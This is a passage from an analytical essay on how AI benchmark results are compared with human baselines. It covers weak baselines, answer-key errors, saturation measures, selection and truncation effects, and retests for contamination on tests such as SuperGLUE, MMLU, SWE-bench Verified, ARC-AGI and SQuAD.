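| Switchboard | 5.9% error | October 2016 | 5.1% error | August 2017 | Ten months later |
| MATH | 90% | Mid-2024 | 40% | Mid-2022 | Two years earlier |

On ImageNet, the winner of the 2013 competition had an error rate of 11.7%, Microsoft reported 4.94% in February 2015, and the 2017 winner reached 2.25%. Of the three human baselines, the 2.4% error rate is the least reliable because it rests on only 204 photographs, which were slightly easier than average for the best system of the time.

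The ten-month difference hardly matters for Switchboard, because the recordings date from the early 1990s and systems took more than two decades to match people under either figure. The two-year difference matters far more for MATH, because the benchmark came out in 2021 and systems took a little over one year to match the doctoral student and a little over three to match the medallist.

These shifts can change the comparison between old and new benchmarks. Counting from the first ImageNet competition in 2010, systems took about three and a half years to match the 12.0% baseline, hardly longer than they took to match the medallist on MATH. But they took more than five times as long to match the 2.4% baseline on ImageNet as they did to match the doctoral student on MATH. Systems matched people faster on MATH, the newer benchmark, in both comparisons, but how much faster depends heavily on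 which people the chart maker chose.

A small error in a human baseline can shift the date when AI systems pass it by more than a year. On SuperGLUE, Google's T5 model scored 88.9 in October 2019, and Microsoft's DeBERTa passed the human baseline of 89.8 in January 2021. If the baseline had been one point lower, systems would have reached it 15 months earlier. One point is about the size of the baseline's sampling error, because most of its component scores come from only 100 to 500 questions.

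### Audits of the baselines

GLUE had no complete human baseline when it came out in 2018. Nangia and Bowman (2019) supplied one in *Human vs. Muppet*, when the best system scored 83.9. They gave online workers brief instructions and 20 examples for each task, and took the majority answer of five workers on each test question. The workers averaged 87.1, only 3.2 points above the best system, and beat it on six of the nine tasks. Nangia and Bowman called this a conservative estimate because the workers were not experts and had hardly any training. Systems passed it within weeks.

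The people had seen 20 examples per task, while the systems at the top of the leaderboard had learned from thousands on most of the tests. To see how much this difference mattered, Nangia and Bowman also trained BERT, a leading language model at the time, on much less data, and it did poorly. The difference makes the comparison a poor way to judge how quickly people and systems learn a task, but it won't matter to a company that just needs a sentence classifier.

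Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, examined the human baselines for SuperGLUE and the two versions of SQuAD. On six of SuperGLUE's ten tasks, at least one of the five best systems beat the human score. But on almost every task, the people had answered only part of the test, while the systems had answered all of it. For BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about a passage, the people answered 100 questions, about 3% of the test, and got 89.0% right. With so few questions, their true score could plausibly be anywhere from about 81% to 94%, which includes the best system's 92.4%.

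Pay varied just as much. Workers earned $23.75 an hour on six of the tasks and $17 on another. On ReCoRD, where the reader fills in a missing name in a news story, 2,257 workers earned an average of $3.60 an hour, and the systems beat the human baseline by a large margin. Declerck and colleagues suggested that low pay was one reason for the gap. They had no experiment that varied the pay, so this is a guess, but a plausible one, since poorly paid workers may read less carefully.

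On SQuAD 1.1, where the answer is a phrase from the passage, the scoring put people at a disadvantage. The benchmark's makers collected at least three answers to every question, treated one as the human answer and marked it against the others. A worker who highlights "in 1862" when the others highlight "1862" has understood the passage but doesn't get an exact match. A system trained on tens of thousands of such answers can learn how much of a phrase the workers usually highlight. Declerck and colleagues judged that the method probably underestimates human performance. The results fit that judgment: the best system led the human baseline by 8.3 points on SQuAD 1.1, but by 4.1 on SQuAD 2.0, where the human answer was a majority vote.

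Their audit concentrates on ways the comparison disadvantages people, but majority voting raises the human score. The human scores on the SuperGLUE leaderboard usually come from the majority answers of a small group of workers. If five workers each get 80% of the answers right and make their mistakes independently, their majority answer is right 94% of the time. Real workers tend to make the same mistakes, so the benefit is smaller, but a single worker would still normally score below the group. A system therefore probably surpassed a single person at these tasks somewhat earlier than the chart shows.

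Declerck and colleagues concluded that the claims of superhuman performance had no sound basis, but added that nobody had shown the opposite either. They asked benchmark makers to train and pay human test-takers properly, to describe who these people were and how they were scored, and to publish every individual answer so other researchers could recalculate the human score. Publishing the answers is probably the most useful of these. It costs almost nothing and would let a reader replace the committee's score with that of a typical worker or the best one.

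The largest review of such baselines is by Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025), *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency*. They drew up a checklist from the literature on social science measurement and AI evaluation, and used it to examine 115 human baselines. They concluded that the usual methods are neither rigorous enough nor documented well enough to support firm claims about whether people or AI systems perform better. They recommended that researchers decide which population to compare a system with before recruiting anyone, give people and systems the same questions and instructions, and report the uncertainty in the human score.

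Reporting standards now ask for some of this information. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for tests of chemical and biological risk, requires developers to report how many people took part, their qualifications, how they were recruited, the uncertainty in the results, and any important differences between the human and AI tests. *BetterBench* (2024), a scheme for grading benchmarks, awards 15 points to a benchmark that gives a human score and explains how it was obtained, 10 for a score without an explanation, and none if there is no score. This encourages openness but doesn't measure the quality of the baseline, so MMLU's expert estimate would probably earn all 15 points even though it includes guesses.

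### Mistakes in the answer key

Every benchmark has some questions whose official answer is wrong or debatable. Declerck and colleagues found several in SuperGLUE. One passage says that shower gel is an effective and perfectly acceptable substitute for shampoo, but the official answer to whether it is bad to wash your hair with shower gel is "true". In another question, about what changes an object's motion, "Mass of the object" is marked correct but "The object's mass" is marked wrong.

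Such mistakes lower the score of a careful person, who loses points for right answers, but they may not lower the score of a system trained on questions written by the same workers, if those questions contain the same kinds of mistake. Suppose 10 of the 100 yes-or-no questions on a test have the wrong official answer. A person who knows 95% of the answers scores about 86. A system that gets only 90% of the 90 correctly marked questions right, but has learned to give the official answer on eight of the ten faulty ones, scores 89. With a corrected answer key, the person would score 95 and the system 83.

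Nobody has measured how large this effect is on SuperGLUE. The system's biggest lead, 7.8 points, is on MultiRC, the task with the two versions of "the object's mass". Declerck and colleagues looked for faulty questions mainly in tasks like this one, where the human score was suspiciously low. They also cited tests in which ChatGPT, without any task-specific training, scored below the human baseline on all five SuperGLUE tasks it was given. Specialized systems had beaten people on three of those tasks, and some of their lead could have come from learning how the workers wrote and answered questions. But ChatGPT may well have been worse at the tasks in early 2023, which would produce the same result.

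This problem affects more recent benchmarks less because developers usually test models on them without first training the models on a matching set. A model can still learn the answer key's mistakes if the test itself was in its training data. Otherwise, those mistakes lower the model's score just as they lower people's scores.

Errors in MMLU probably lower the systems' scores more than they lower the expert baseline. Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024), in *Are We Done with MMLU?*, rechecked 5,700 of its questions and estimated that about 6.5% of the whole benchmark contains an error. A system with perfect knowledge would therefore score roughly 93% or 94%. The 89.8% for experts comes largely from results on real exams, whose examiners presumably used a better key. Experts who took MMLU itself might well score lower, in which case systems would have passed them sooner.

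A much larger figure, 42%, circulates as an error rate for GSM8K, a set of primary-school word problems. It appears in Stanford HAI's warning about invalid questions and comes from *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025). The paper's method uses odd patterns in the answers of many models to rank questions by how suspicious they look, and experts then check the top of the list. The vertical axis of Stanford HAI's chart is labelled "Precision@50", which is the share of the 50 most suspicious questions that turn out to be bad. This isn't an error rate for the whole test, because those 50 questions were selected for being likely to be bad.

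The chart seems to contain another mistake. Any share of 50 questions is an even percentage, but three of the nine bars have the values 9%, 23% and 31%. The values make sense if they are counts instead. Experts would then have found 42 bad questions among the first 50 for GSM8K, or 84%, which is exactly the highest precision that Stanford HAI quotes from the same study. On that reading, the detection method's precision would be twice what the chart suggests, and the 42 bad questions would be about 3% of GSM8K's 1,319 test questions. There are certainly more further down the list. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) searched the whole test by another method, removed 110 questions and corrected the answers to 10, or about 9% in total. That is far below 42%, but it is enough to matter when the best systems score above 90%.

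### The SWE-bench Verified ratio

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real bugs and feature requests from public software projects. A system passes if its code change makes the project's tests succeed. The 60% and "close to 100%" that Stanford HAI reported for 2024 and 2025 are percentages of the human baseline, not of the 500 tasks.

The chapter gives Claude Sonnet 4.5 a raw score of 77.2% in September 2025. If that is slightly below the human baseline, the baseline must be roughly 78% to 81%. The Stanford HAI report doesn't document a source for any such figure. The chapter's appendix says the AI scores come from leaderboards, company papers and product releases, and lists the works cited, but it gives no human baselines.

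No obvious outside source supplies the missing human score. OpenAI hired 93 software developers to create the Verified set in 2024, but they checked whether the problems and tests were fair and did not solve the problems under timed conditions. The original developers of each project did solve them, and the benchmark's tests come from their solutions, so by that standard the human score is 100%. The best system would then be at about 77% of the human baseline.

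METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) comes closest to an independent human measurement. METR, an organization that tests AI capabilities, asked four people who maintain three of the projects to review 296 AI-written changes, along with 47 human-written ones that the projects had already accepted. The reviewers accepted only 68% of the human-written changes. METR reports the acceptance of AI changes as a percentage of this figure, so that the same reviewers judge both. The 68% is not a suitable human line for ordinary SWE-bench scores, which measure whether code passes the tests rather than whether a maintainer would accept it. It could also easily be off by more than 10 points, because it is based on only 47 changes.

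The starting point of the rise is doubtful too. If the baseline is about 80%, then 60% of it is a raw score of 48%, close to the 49% that Anthropic reported for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October 2024. But Stanford HAI's 2025 report gave the best score of 2024 as 71.7%, or about 90% of the same baseline, from OpenAI's announcement of o3 that December. There is a case for leaving that score out, because it was OpenAI's own claim about a model it hadn't yet released. Including it shrinks the most quoted jump in the 2026 report from about 40 points to about 10.

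In the opening takeaways of its full report, Stanford HAI said that performance had gone from 60% to near 100% "of meeting the human baseline". Its web summary leaves out the quoted words, and so do other writers. *The Stanford AI Index 2026 and Codex CLI* (2026), a blog post for software teams, has "SWE-bench at 100%" in its title and describes the figures as scores in its text. AI Accelerator Institute's *8 stats that show AI got smarter faster than it got safer* sets "SWE-bench near 100%" beside a 56% pass rate on a security test and advises buyers to look at both numbers. The advice is fine, but the numbers are on different scales, since the first is relative to the human baseline and the second is a pass rate.

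### When a rough baseline is enough

A precise human score is arguably unnecessary once AI systems score far above any reasonable estimate of it, because they would still score higher if the estimate were corrected.

This is a good reply for several of the benchmarks. Since 2017, systems have made fewer errors on ImageNet than even the imaginary annotator with two people's knowledge. On GPQA Diamond, the best system of 2025 scored well above both groups of experts. OpenAI reported that its o1 model scored 94.8% on MATH in 2024, above a three-time Olympiad gold medallist. That margin is modest, since the medallist missed only two of 20 problems, which the MATH paper attributes to arithmetic slips. It is hard to imagine a better human study putting typical specialists back in front on any of the three.

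A rough human baseline doesn't work for SuperGLUE, where the best systems' average score was only a point or two above that of the committee of workers, and many of the human scores come from 100 questions. It doesn't work for MMLU either, because the expert estimate is so close to the highest score possible with the errors in its answer key. On MMMU, the best system in the AI Index chapter falls between the middle and best students, so whether it is above the human baseline depends on which students are used. On OSWorld, the best system of 2025 was still about six points behind a group of computer science students, and experienced office workers might have scored higher than the students. SWE-bench Verified and HumanEval have no measured human score on the tests themselves.

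The reply also supports only the claim that systems now beat people on these tests. The claim that they beat people sooner on newer tests depends on when a system first crossed the human line. A score far above that line today doesn't establish the date. On benchmarks where scores rose quickly, such as GPQA Diamond, any sensible baseline gives nearly the same date. On slower ones, the date will remain uncertain however far ahead the systems are now.

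The baselines for SQuAD, GLUE and SuperGLUE, which came out between 2016 and 2019, rest mainly on online workers with little training, and systems passed them quickly. The baselines for MMLU, GPQA and MMMU come from, respectively, exam candidates in the top 5%, doctoral-level specialists and students tested in their own subjects. Because a higher baseline takes longer to reach, some of the steepness of the 2018 and 2019 curves may come from undemanding baselines, and some of the slight slowdown that Contextual AI noticed afterwards may come from stricter ones. Stricter baselines make progress on the most recent tests look slower, yet systems still reached the experts' scores on GPQA Diamond within about a year.

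## Which benchmarks are plotted, and how long they last

Even with a perfect human baseline for every test, a chart maker has to choose which tests to plot. Kiela and colleagues plotted six in 2021 and Our World in Data plots twelve, out of thousands published. If the old benchmarks on a chart lasted longer than was typical for their time, or the new ones less long, the trend toward shorter-lived benchmarks could come from the selection rather than from faster progress in AI.

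### Surveys of many benchmarks

*Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2022) covers results for 3,765 benchmarks in computer vision and language processing. The data go back to 2008 and came from Papers With Code, a website that gathered benchmark results from research papers. Only about half of the benchmarks (1,935) had results from three or more dates.

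The team took 654 benchmarks with longer records and sorted their curves of best scores by shape. Some benchmarks have several measures, so there were 1,079 curves. About 43% climbed steadily, 35% rose early and then levelled off, and 22% stayed nearly flat for a long time before a sudden jump. The popular charts give little sign that so many curves level off early.

Ott and colleagues concluded that many benchmarks quickly approach saturation, and that this was especially marked in recent years. But they didn't measure the time to the human line. They expressed each new record as a share of the total gain on that benchmark:

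(new record − previous record) / (last record − first record)

These shares always add up to 100% by the last record, even if people would score far higher. A curve may level off because scores have reached the benchmark's ceiling or because researchers have lost interest, as the paper acknowledges. The data also have large gaps. In a spot check, Ott and colleagues estimated that Papers With Code had captured only about a third of the papers with record results.

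Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, looked at 60 text benchmarks for language models and used "saturated" in the strict sense, to mean that the scores of the best models no longer distinguish them. They calculated an index from the best score on each benchmark, s₁, and the fifth-best, s₅:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / E

saturation index = exp(−R²)

E is the standard error of the difference, roughly the gap that luck alone would produce on a test with a limited number of questions. The index is 1 if the top five models are tied, and about 0.02 if the best leads the fifth by twice the standard error. Akhtar and colleagues called saturation high from 0.7 and very high from 0.9. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had high or very high saturation, including 14 with very high saturation.

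The exact count depends heavily on how they calculated E. With n questions, their formula is:

E = √[(s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / √n]

The textbook formula divides by n, the number of questions, but Akhtar and colleagues divided by the square root of n so that a few enormous benchmarks wouldn't dominate the results. This treats a test of 500 questions as if it had about 22. On MATH-500, which has 500 problems from MATH, the top five models scored between 98.2% and 99.2%, which gives an index of 0.92. With the textbook formula, the index would be about 0.14, and the benchmark would move from very high saturation to low. When Akhtar and colleagues applied the textbook formula to the whole collection, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category out of five. The order of the benchmarks hardly changed, so the index is better for ranking them than for counting how many are saturated.

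The index doesn't use human baselines, and it can give a benchmark a very different lifetime from the charts. GPQA was published in November 2023, and within ten months o1-preview had matched one group of experts on its Diamond subset, so it looks short-lived on a chart with a human baseline. But *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, credits GPQA with "remarkable staying power" and calls it saturated only in May 2026. The test was still useful for comparing models for more than a year after systems had matched those experts.

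### What a snapshot can show about speed

Akhtar and colleagues also found high or very high saturation in 42.9% of benchmarks less than 24 months old and 54.5% of those more than 60 months old. The difference is not statistically significant. If the three age groups were about equal in size, each would have only about 20 benchmarks, and chance would often produce a gap this large. In a statistical model that included several benchmark properties, age and the number of questions were the most consistent predictors of saturation. This supports a link between age and saturation but doesn't establish how quickly benchmarks saturate.

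A snapshot can't show how quickly benchmarks became saturated, because it doesn't record when each one did. An eight-year-old benchmark that is saturated today may have become so after one year or seven.

The weak link between a benchmark's age and saturation could equally be evidence for or against acceleration. Suppose every benchmark, old or new, has the same chance of becoming saturated in any given year, and then stays saturated. If 43% are saturated at an average age of one year, about 94% should be saturated by the age of five. Akhtar and colleagues found that only 54.5% of the oldest group were. One explanation is that new benchmarks become saturated much faster than old ones used to.

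There are also more ordinary explanations. Some benchmarks may be hard to saturate at any age. A benchmark can also leave the saturated group when a much better model spreads out the top scores again. The selection probably left out many old, saturated tests, because benchmarks taken from developers' reports had to appear in at least five reports from 2022 or later. Deveci and Ataman (2025) observed in *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* that developers tend to stop reporting a benchmark once their models do well on it.

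Deveci and Ataman came closer to following benchmarks by year of publication. They listed 52 that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had used to test their models, and checked whether any of the three companies' models had scored at least 80% by August 2025. Their figures give the following totals:

| Year of publication | Benchmarks | At least one model scored 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 2015–2023 | 18 | 16 |
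| 2024 | 16 | 8 |
| 2025 | 18 | 3 |

Their claim that models had surpassed nearly all the benchmarks from before 2025 is too strong, since 10 of those 34 were still below the 80% threshold. Models did reach 80% on half of the 2024 benchmarks within 20 months, which is impressive, but some of those benchmarks were only partly new. MATH-500 comes from a benchmark published in 2021, and MMMLU is a translation of MMLU. The threshold also isn't the human baseline, and models may have started close to 80% on some tests.

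More importantly, the table has no baseline for the 2024 result. A larger share of older benchmarks have reached the threshold because models have had longer to improve on them, which would happen even if progress were steady. To show acceleration, Deveci and Ataman would have needed to know how many benchmarks from an earlier year, such as 2016, had reached the threshold at the same age.

### How leaving out unbeaten benchmarks creates a trend

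Systems had reached the human baseline on all six benchmarks in the original 2021 chart. A chart restricted to such benchmarks can show acceleration where there is none, because it includes a recent benchmark only if systems reached the baseline quickly. Statisticians call this problem right truncation.

Suppose that systems take between 1 and 20 years to match people on a new benchmark, that every whole number of years is equally likely, and that this never changes. Suppose also that in 2021 someone draws a chart of the benchmarks on which systems have already matched people.

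| Year of publication | Longest time that could appear on the chart | Average time on the chart | Share of benchmarks beaten by 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 20 years | 10.5 years | 100% |
| 2009 | 12 years | 6.5 years | 60% |
| 2018 | 3 years | 2 years | 15% |

The average time to beat a benchmark on the chart falls from 10.5 years to 2, although nothing about AI progress has changed. The average falls because the chart leaves out benchmarks that haven't been beaten yet, so it includes 1998 benchmarks that took 15 years to beat but not 2018 benchmarks that will take just as long.

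Truncation could easily have produced the pattern in the original chart. Systems took more than three years to match people on MNIST, Switchboard and ImageNet, and less than three on SQuAD 1.1, SQuAD 2.0 and GLUE. If benchmark lifetimes were constant, six beaten benchmarks from those years would split exactly this way nearly a third of the time.

Researchers can test this explanation. If benchmark lifetimes hadn't changed, systems should have beaten only 15% of the 2018 benchmarks by 2021. They had beaten at least four by then: SQuAD 2.0, GLUE, and MultiRC and ReCoRD, two reading tests that later became part of SuperGLUE. For four to be 15%, researchers must have published about 27 benchmarks with human baselines in 2018, and systems must still have been behind people on 23 of them.

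That is possible, since Ott and colleagues reported that researchers introduced many new language benchmarks, for a wide variety of tasks, in 2018 and 2019. But a low percentage wouldn't prove that lifetimes were constant either, because many benchmarks stay unbeaten only for lack of attempts. Half of the benchmarks in the survey never had results from three different dates.

A fairer test would take every benchmark that attracted sustained work, including the unbeaten ones, and calculate the share that systems beat within a fixed period of publication, such as three years. Older and newer benchmarks would then get the same amount of time. In the imaginary example, this share is 15% for every publication year, whereas a real acceleration would make it higher for later years. The surveys by Ott, Akhtar, Deveci and their colleagues don't include this calculation. Until someone does it, the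 shorter lifetimes on the charts are weak evidence that benchmarks in general don't last as long as they used to.

Some indirect evidence suggests that truncation affected the early charts. If it did, charts redrawn later should show longer lifetimes for recent benchmarks, because systems will have had time to reach the human baseline on the slower ones. Systems took about three years to reach the baseline on MMLU and MATH, which came out in 2020 and 2021, compared with about a year on GLUE. But MMLU and MATH are also harder tests with stricter human baselines, so truncation probably explains only part of the difference.

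Selection can also make older benchmarks look longer-lived than they typically were. MNIST is famous partly because researchers kept using it for decades. A test from the 1990s that systems mastered in a year would have been much less useful, and chart makers today may never have heard of it.

Stanford's researchers left some benchmarks out of the 2023 edition of the annual AI Index because scores had barely improved, according to an interview with Vanessa Parli, a member of the project's steering committee, in Stanford HAI's *AI Benchmarks Hit Saturation* (2023). They had examined more than 50 benchmarks and found minimal progress on most of them that year. The best ImageNet score, for example, had risen by just 0.1 percentage points from about 91%. Parli's explanation was that there was little improvement left to make. This is reasonable for ImageNet, but leaving out flat curves makes progress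 across a collection of benchmarks look faster than it was.

### What else changed between old and new tests

Even with a complete set of benchmarks, which would fix truncation, comparing 1998 with 2023 would mean comparing different kinds of tests. The charts begin with handwriting, speech and photographs and move to language. Ott and colleagues found that large gains in language processing clustered around 2018 and 2019, while progress in computer vision followed a wide range of patterns.

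The systems also became more general. A program that read handwritten digits in 2000 could do nothing else, whereas a language model can take dozens of tests on the day it comes out. Akhtar and colleagues found 190 benchmarks in 61 reports from AI developers. Deveci and Ataman observed that a model that improves on one benchmark usually improves on others of the same type. Several curves on a chart may therefore cross the human line because of the same advance, so a chart with a dozen curves provides far fewer independent pieces of evidence than it has curves.

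This can produce an apparent trend even without truncation. In the second half of 2024 or shortly before, systems reached roughly average human performance on ARC-AGI-1 (a set of visual puzzles released in 2019), reached 90% on MATH (2021), and matched experts on GPQA Diamond (2023). A chart of these three would show lifetimes falling from five years to a little over three, then to less than one. The progress was real, but it came in a burst in a single year, and the older tests had longer lifetimes because they were released earlier.

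Two changes should have made newer benchmarks last longer. One is the switch to testing models with few or no worked examples, which the team at Contextual AI gave as a reason its newer curves are slightly less steep. The other is that experts now write more of the questions, and Akhtar and colleagues found less saturation on expert-written benchmarks than on others of a similar age. Both changes count against the idea that benchmarks have short lifetimes because the tests have changed.

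Test makers now also choose questions according to what current models can't do. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends a starting score between 0.1% and 10%. It also repeats advice from Ofir Press, one of the creators of SWE-bench, to write questions so hard that a model three times better would still score zero. Such tests should last longer than easy ones, but choosing questions this way can exaggerate the first gains.

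Suppose two equally good models each answer a random 20% of 1,000 candidate questions correctly. The benchmark's makers keep only the 800 that model A got wrong. Model A now scores 0% and model B scores 20%, although B is no better. Real models often fail on the same questions, so the effect is smaller in practice. This effect can explain a quick rise in scores in the first months after publication, but not a rise to nearly 100%.

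A benchmark's lifetime is counted from its publication, not from when work on it begins. This matters more for difficult tests because they take longer to build. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, considers 50 new tasks that would each take a specialist 32 hours. Having two people attempt every task would require 3,200 hours of skilled work and could easily cost more than a million dollars. The essay warns that models, which keep improving in the meantime, could master a test before it is finished. A test that takes a year to build will have a published lifetime one year shorter than if it had come out immediately.

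More people are also trying to raise the scores. Ott and colleagues found that among language datasets with first results in 2018, the most popular 22% appeared in as many papers as all the others combined. Chart makers mostly choose from the popular group. If ten times as many researchers work on a benchmark, they may well reach the human line sooner without making faster progress per hour of work. This distinction hardly matters for predicting when AI will pass the next test, since the extra effort is one reason AI is improving. But it is very important for longer-term forecasts, because the number of researchers and their funding can't keep growing tenfold.

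The tests have changed even within the past few years. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) describes benchmarks as a "moving battery", because tests stop distinguishing between models as scores approach the ceiling, and researchers turn to others. Benchmarks have traditionally used short, text-only questions that are easy to mark and that experts can answer better than AI. Epoch AI's essay argues that this format no longer works and that test makers will have to give up at least one of those features.

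### Successive versions of the same test

Comparing tests by the same makers removes some of these differences. The best example is ARC-AGI, a series in which people and AI systems have to work out unstated rules. Its makers look for tasks that are easy for people but hard for current AI, and they have published three versions.

ARC-AGI-1 came out in November 2019. Language models improved slowly on it for more than four years, and OpenAI's GPT-4o scored only about 5% in 2024. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 76%, or 88% with much more computing power, which was around or above the average test-taker's level. ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025, and the best systems at first scored in single digits. By February 2026 a system had scored 84.6%, well above the average test-taker's 60%. Systems took about five years to reach average human performance on the first version and at most eleven months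 on the second.

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the fixed puzzles with small interactive games that have no instructions. People can solve all the games. The best model at release scored 0.50%, according to the April revision of *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper by the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests. The foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% in July and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September.

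| Benchmark | Published | Early best score | Later best score | Time between publication and later score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | November 2019 | About 5% for GPT-4o in 2024 | 76–88% (December 2024) | Five years |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | Single digits | 84.6% (February 2026) | Eleven months |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | 0.50% | 62.7% (September 2026) | Just over five months |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | July 2025 | About 5% | 97.6% on a corrected set (September 2026) | Fourteen months |

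The 62.7% comes from the foundation's Standard harness. A harness is the software that connects a model to a test, passes it information and manages what it can remember. On the same day, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with a different harness that used memory features designed by OpenAI. The foundation treats the lower result as the fair comparison with other models. A chart using the higher score would show AI essentially reaching the human baseline in less than six months, while one using the lower score would show it still well short.

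Scores rose faster on ARC-AGI-3 than on ARC-AGI-2, whichever harness is used. By September 2026, scores on ARC-AGI-3 had reached 62.7% on the less favourable harness. When ARC-AGI-2 was about the same age, the best score for a general-purpose model was about 16%, from xAI's Grok 4. Comparing the tests at the same age avoids truncation, because it works even if neither curve has reached the human line.

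The comparison is strong evidence that models mastered the newer test faster, but not that AI ability itself accelerated by the same factor. The older test's fixed puzzles and the newer test's interactive games require different skills, and ARC-AGI-3 scores also depend on how many actions a model needs compared with people. Scores near zero are also hard to interpret, because a model that scores 0.5% may be one small improvement away from solving many tasks or nowhere near solving them. Models could therefore have started with similar scores on both versions but been much further from human performance on one of them.

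Most of the progress in ARC-AGI-1's five years came in 2024, when models that reason at length before answering arrived. Those models already existed when ARC-AGI-2 came out, so the fall from five years to eleven months largely reflects that one breakthrough. The same breakthrough can't explain why progress was faster on ARC-AGI-3 than on ARC-AGI-2, which makes that result more interesting, but it is only one comparison.

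FrontierMath Tier 4 consists of research-level mathematics problems, and the best score when it launched in July 2025 was about 5%. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and then solved the one problem that no model had yet solved. Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, declared the tier saturated, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

The problem set had changed in between, from 50 problems to 43 in the corrected version of June 2026, described in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Epoch AI had found errors in 42% of FrontierMath problems across all tiers. If the rate was the same in Tier 4 and a model could never earn a point on a faulty problem, a score of 5% on the original would correspond to about 9% on the sound problems. The correction therefore accounts for only a few points of a gain of more than 90. FrontierMath Tier 4 has no conventional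 human baseline, so the gain shows how fast scores approached the ceiling, not how fast they reached human level.

Progress was slower on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level academic questions. The best systems scored below 10% when it came out in January 2025, and Stanford HAI put the gain over one year at 30 percentage points. When Akhtar and colleagues collected their data, the top five models were spread over 11.4 points, and the saturation index was only 0.22. Their reported standard error implies that the best model scored about 38% and the fifth about 26%. The exam was designed to be extremely hard, and models still failed most of it after roughly a year. On FrontierMath Tier 4, by contrast, they went from 5% to nearly 100% in fourteen months. Many of the exam's questions depend on obscure knowledge, and longer reasoning may help less with those than with puzzles and mathematics.

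## Retests of systems that reached the human line

Systems now reach the human line on some benchmarks within months of publication. This counts as progress in the underlying skill only if they can also answer similar questions they haven't seen before. Researchers check this by testing systems on new or altered questions and comparing the scores with the original ones. In retests published in 2026, recent models kept most of their scores but often lost 7 to 16 percentage points.

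DeepSWE, a set of programming tasks, has been used both as a new test to compare with an older one and as the older test in a later comparison. In May 2026, when it was new, VentureBeat reported that models within 30 points of each other on an older benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, were up to 70 points apart on DeepSWE. GPT-5.5 led DeepSWE with 70%, while Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 39% on SWE-bench Pro and zero on DeepSWE. Later that year, Lo and Lo made MaxxBench by changing a requirement or the starting code in each of 89 DeepSWE tasks and updating the solutions and tests to match. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) repeated their comparison with two recent models. Kimi K3.1 Pro solved 83.8% of the original tasks but 68.0% of the altered ones, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved 75.8% of the original tasks and 62.5% of the altered ones.

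Rewording exam questions also lowers scores. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) tested six models from 2024 and 2025 on 100 MMLU questions in their original wording and again with indirect references in place of the familiar terms. Scores fell by 7.0 points on average, and by 19.8 points in both law and ethics. The 100 questions covered six subjects, so the law and ethics results each rest on a small number of questions.

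### Three explanations for a drop

A system may do worse on a retest because its training data included the original questions or answers, a problem researchers call contamination. The new questions may also be harder, for people as well as for AI. Or the system may have a narrower skill than the benchmark's name suggests, and fail on new questions that people find no harder than the originals.

Researchers can find out whether the new questions are harder by giving the old and new sets to the same people. They can detect contamination by writing new questions with the original method and from the same kind of source, so that only the system's familiarity with the questions differs. If the system scores as well on those questions but worse on material from elsewhere, and people do equally well on both, the system's skill is narrow.

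Comparisons without a human control are hard to interpret, because the MaxxBench version of a task might be harder even for a model that has never seen any version of it. VentureBeat took Claude Haiku 4.5's zero as a sign that some models had been overperforming on easier and possibly contaminated tests, but a model that had never seen the earlier tests could also score zero if the new tasks were hard enough.

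Even a faithful rewording can make a question harder. Xiao and Cheng (2026) compared original and reworded questions from four benchmarks in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*. On HellaSwag, where the system picks the likely continuation of a scene, models known to be free of contamination lost about 21 points when the wording changed, and models that researchers had deliberately trained on the test lost no more. HellaSwag's wrong endings are written to be tempting, and rewording them made the questions harder for every model. Some of the 7-point drop on MMLU could have the same cause.

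### New passages for SQuAD

The best-controlled retests are of SQuAD, a benchmark of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. The scores below are F1 scores, which give partial credit when an answer overlaps with the correct phrase.

In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, Jia and Liang (2017) added one misleading sentence to the end of each test paragraph. One paragraph says that the quarterback John Elway won a Super Bowl at 38. The added sentence says that Jeff Dean wore number 37 in "Champ Bowl XXXIV". When asked who was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII, a leading system answered Elway before the sentence was added and Dean afterward.

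When Jia and Liang tried several such sentences and kept the one that lowered the score most, the average score of 16 systems fell from 75.4 to 36.4. People's scores also fell, from 92.6 to 79.5, but much of that drop came from the method, because several attempts at each question gave people more chances to make an ordinary slip. With a single sentence picked at random, the systems still averaged only about 47, while people scored 89.2. The best system of the time scored 84.7 on the original test, below the human 91.2, so the experiment exposed a weakness before systems reached the human line.

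Three years later, the best systems had passed the human line. In *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020) retested more than 100 older and newer SQuAD systems on ordinary text without tricks. They hired online workers to write new questions by the original procedure, first about other Wikipedia articles and then about *New York Times* articles, Reddit posts and Amazon product reviews. The researchers also answered about 1,000 questions from each set themselves, after practising on 500 examples.

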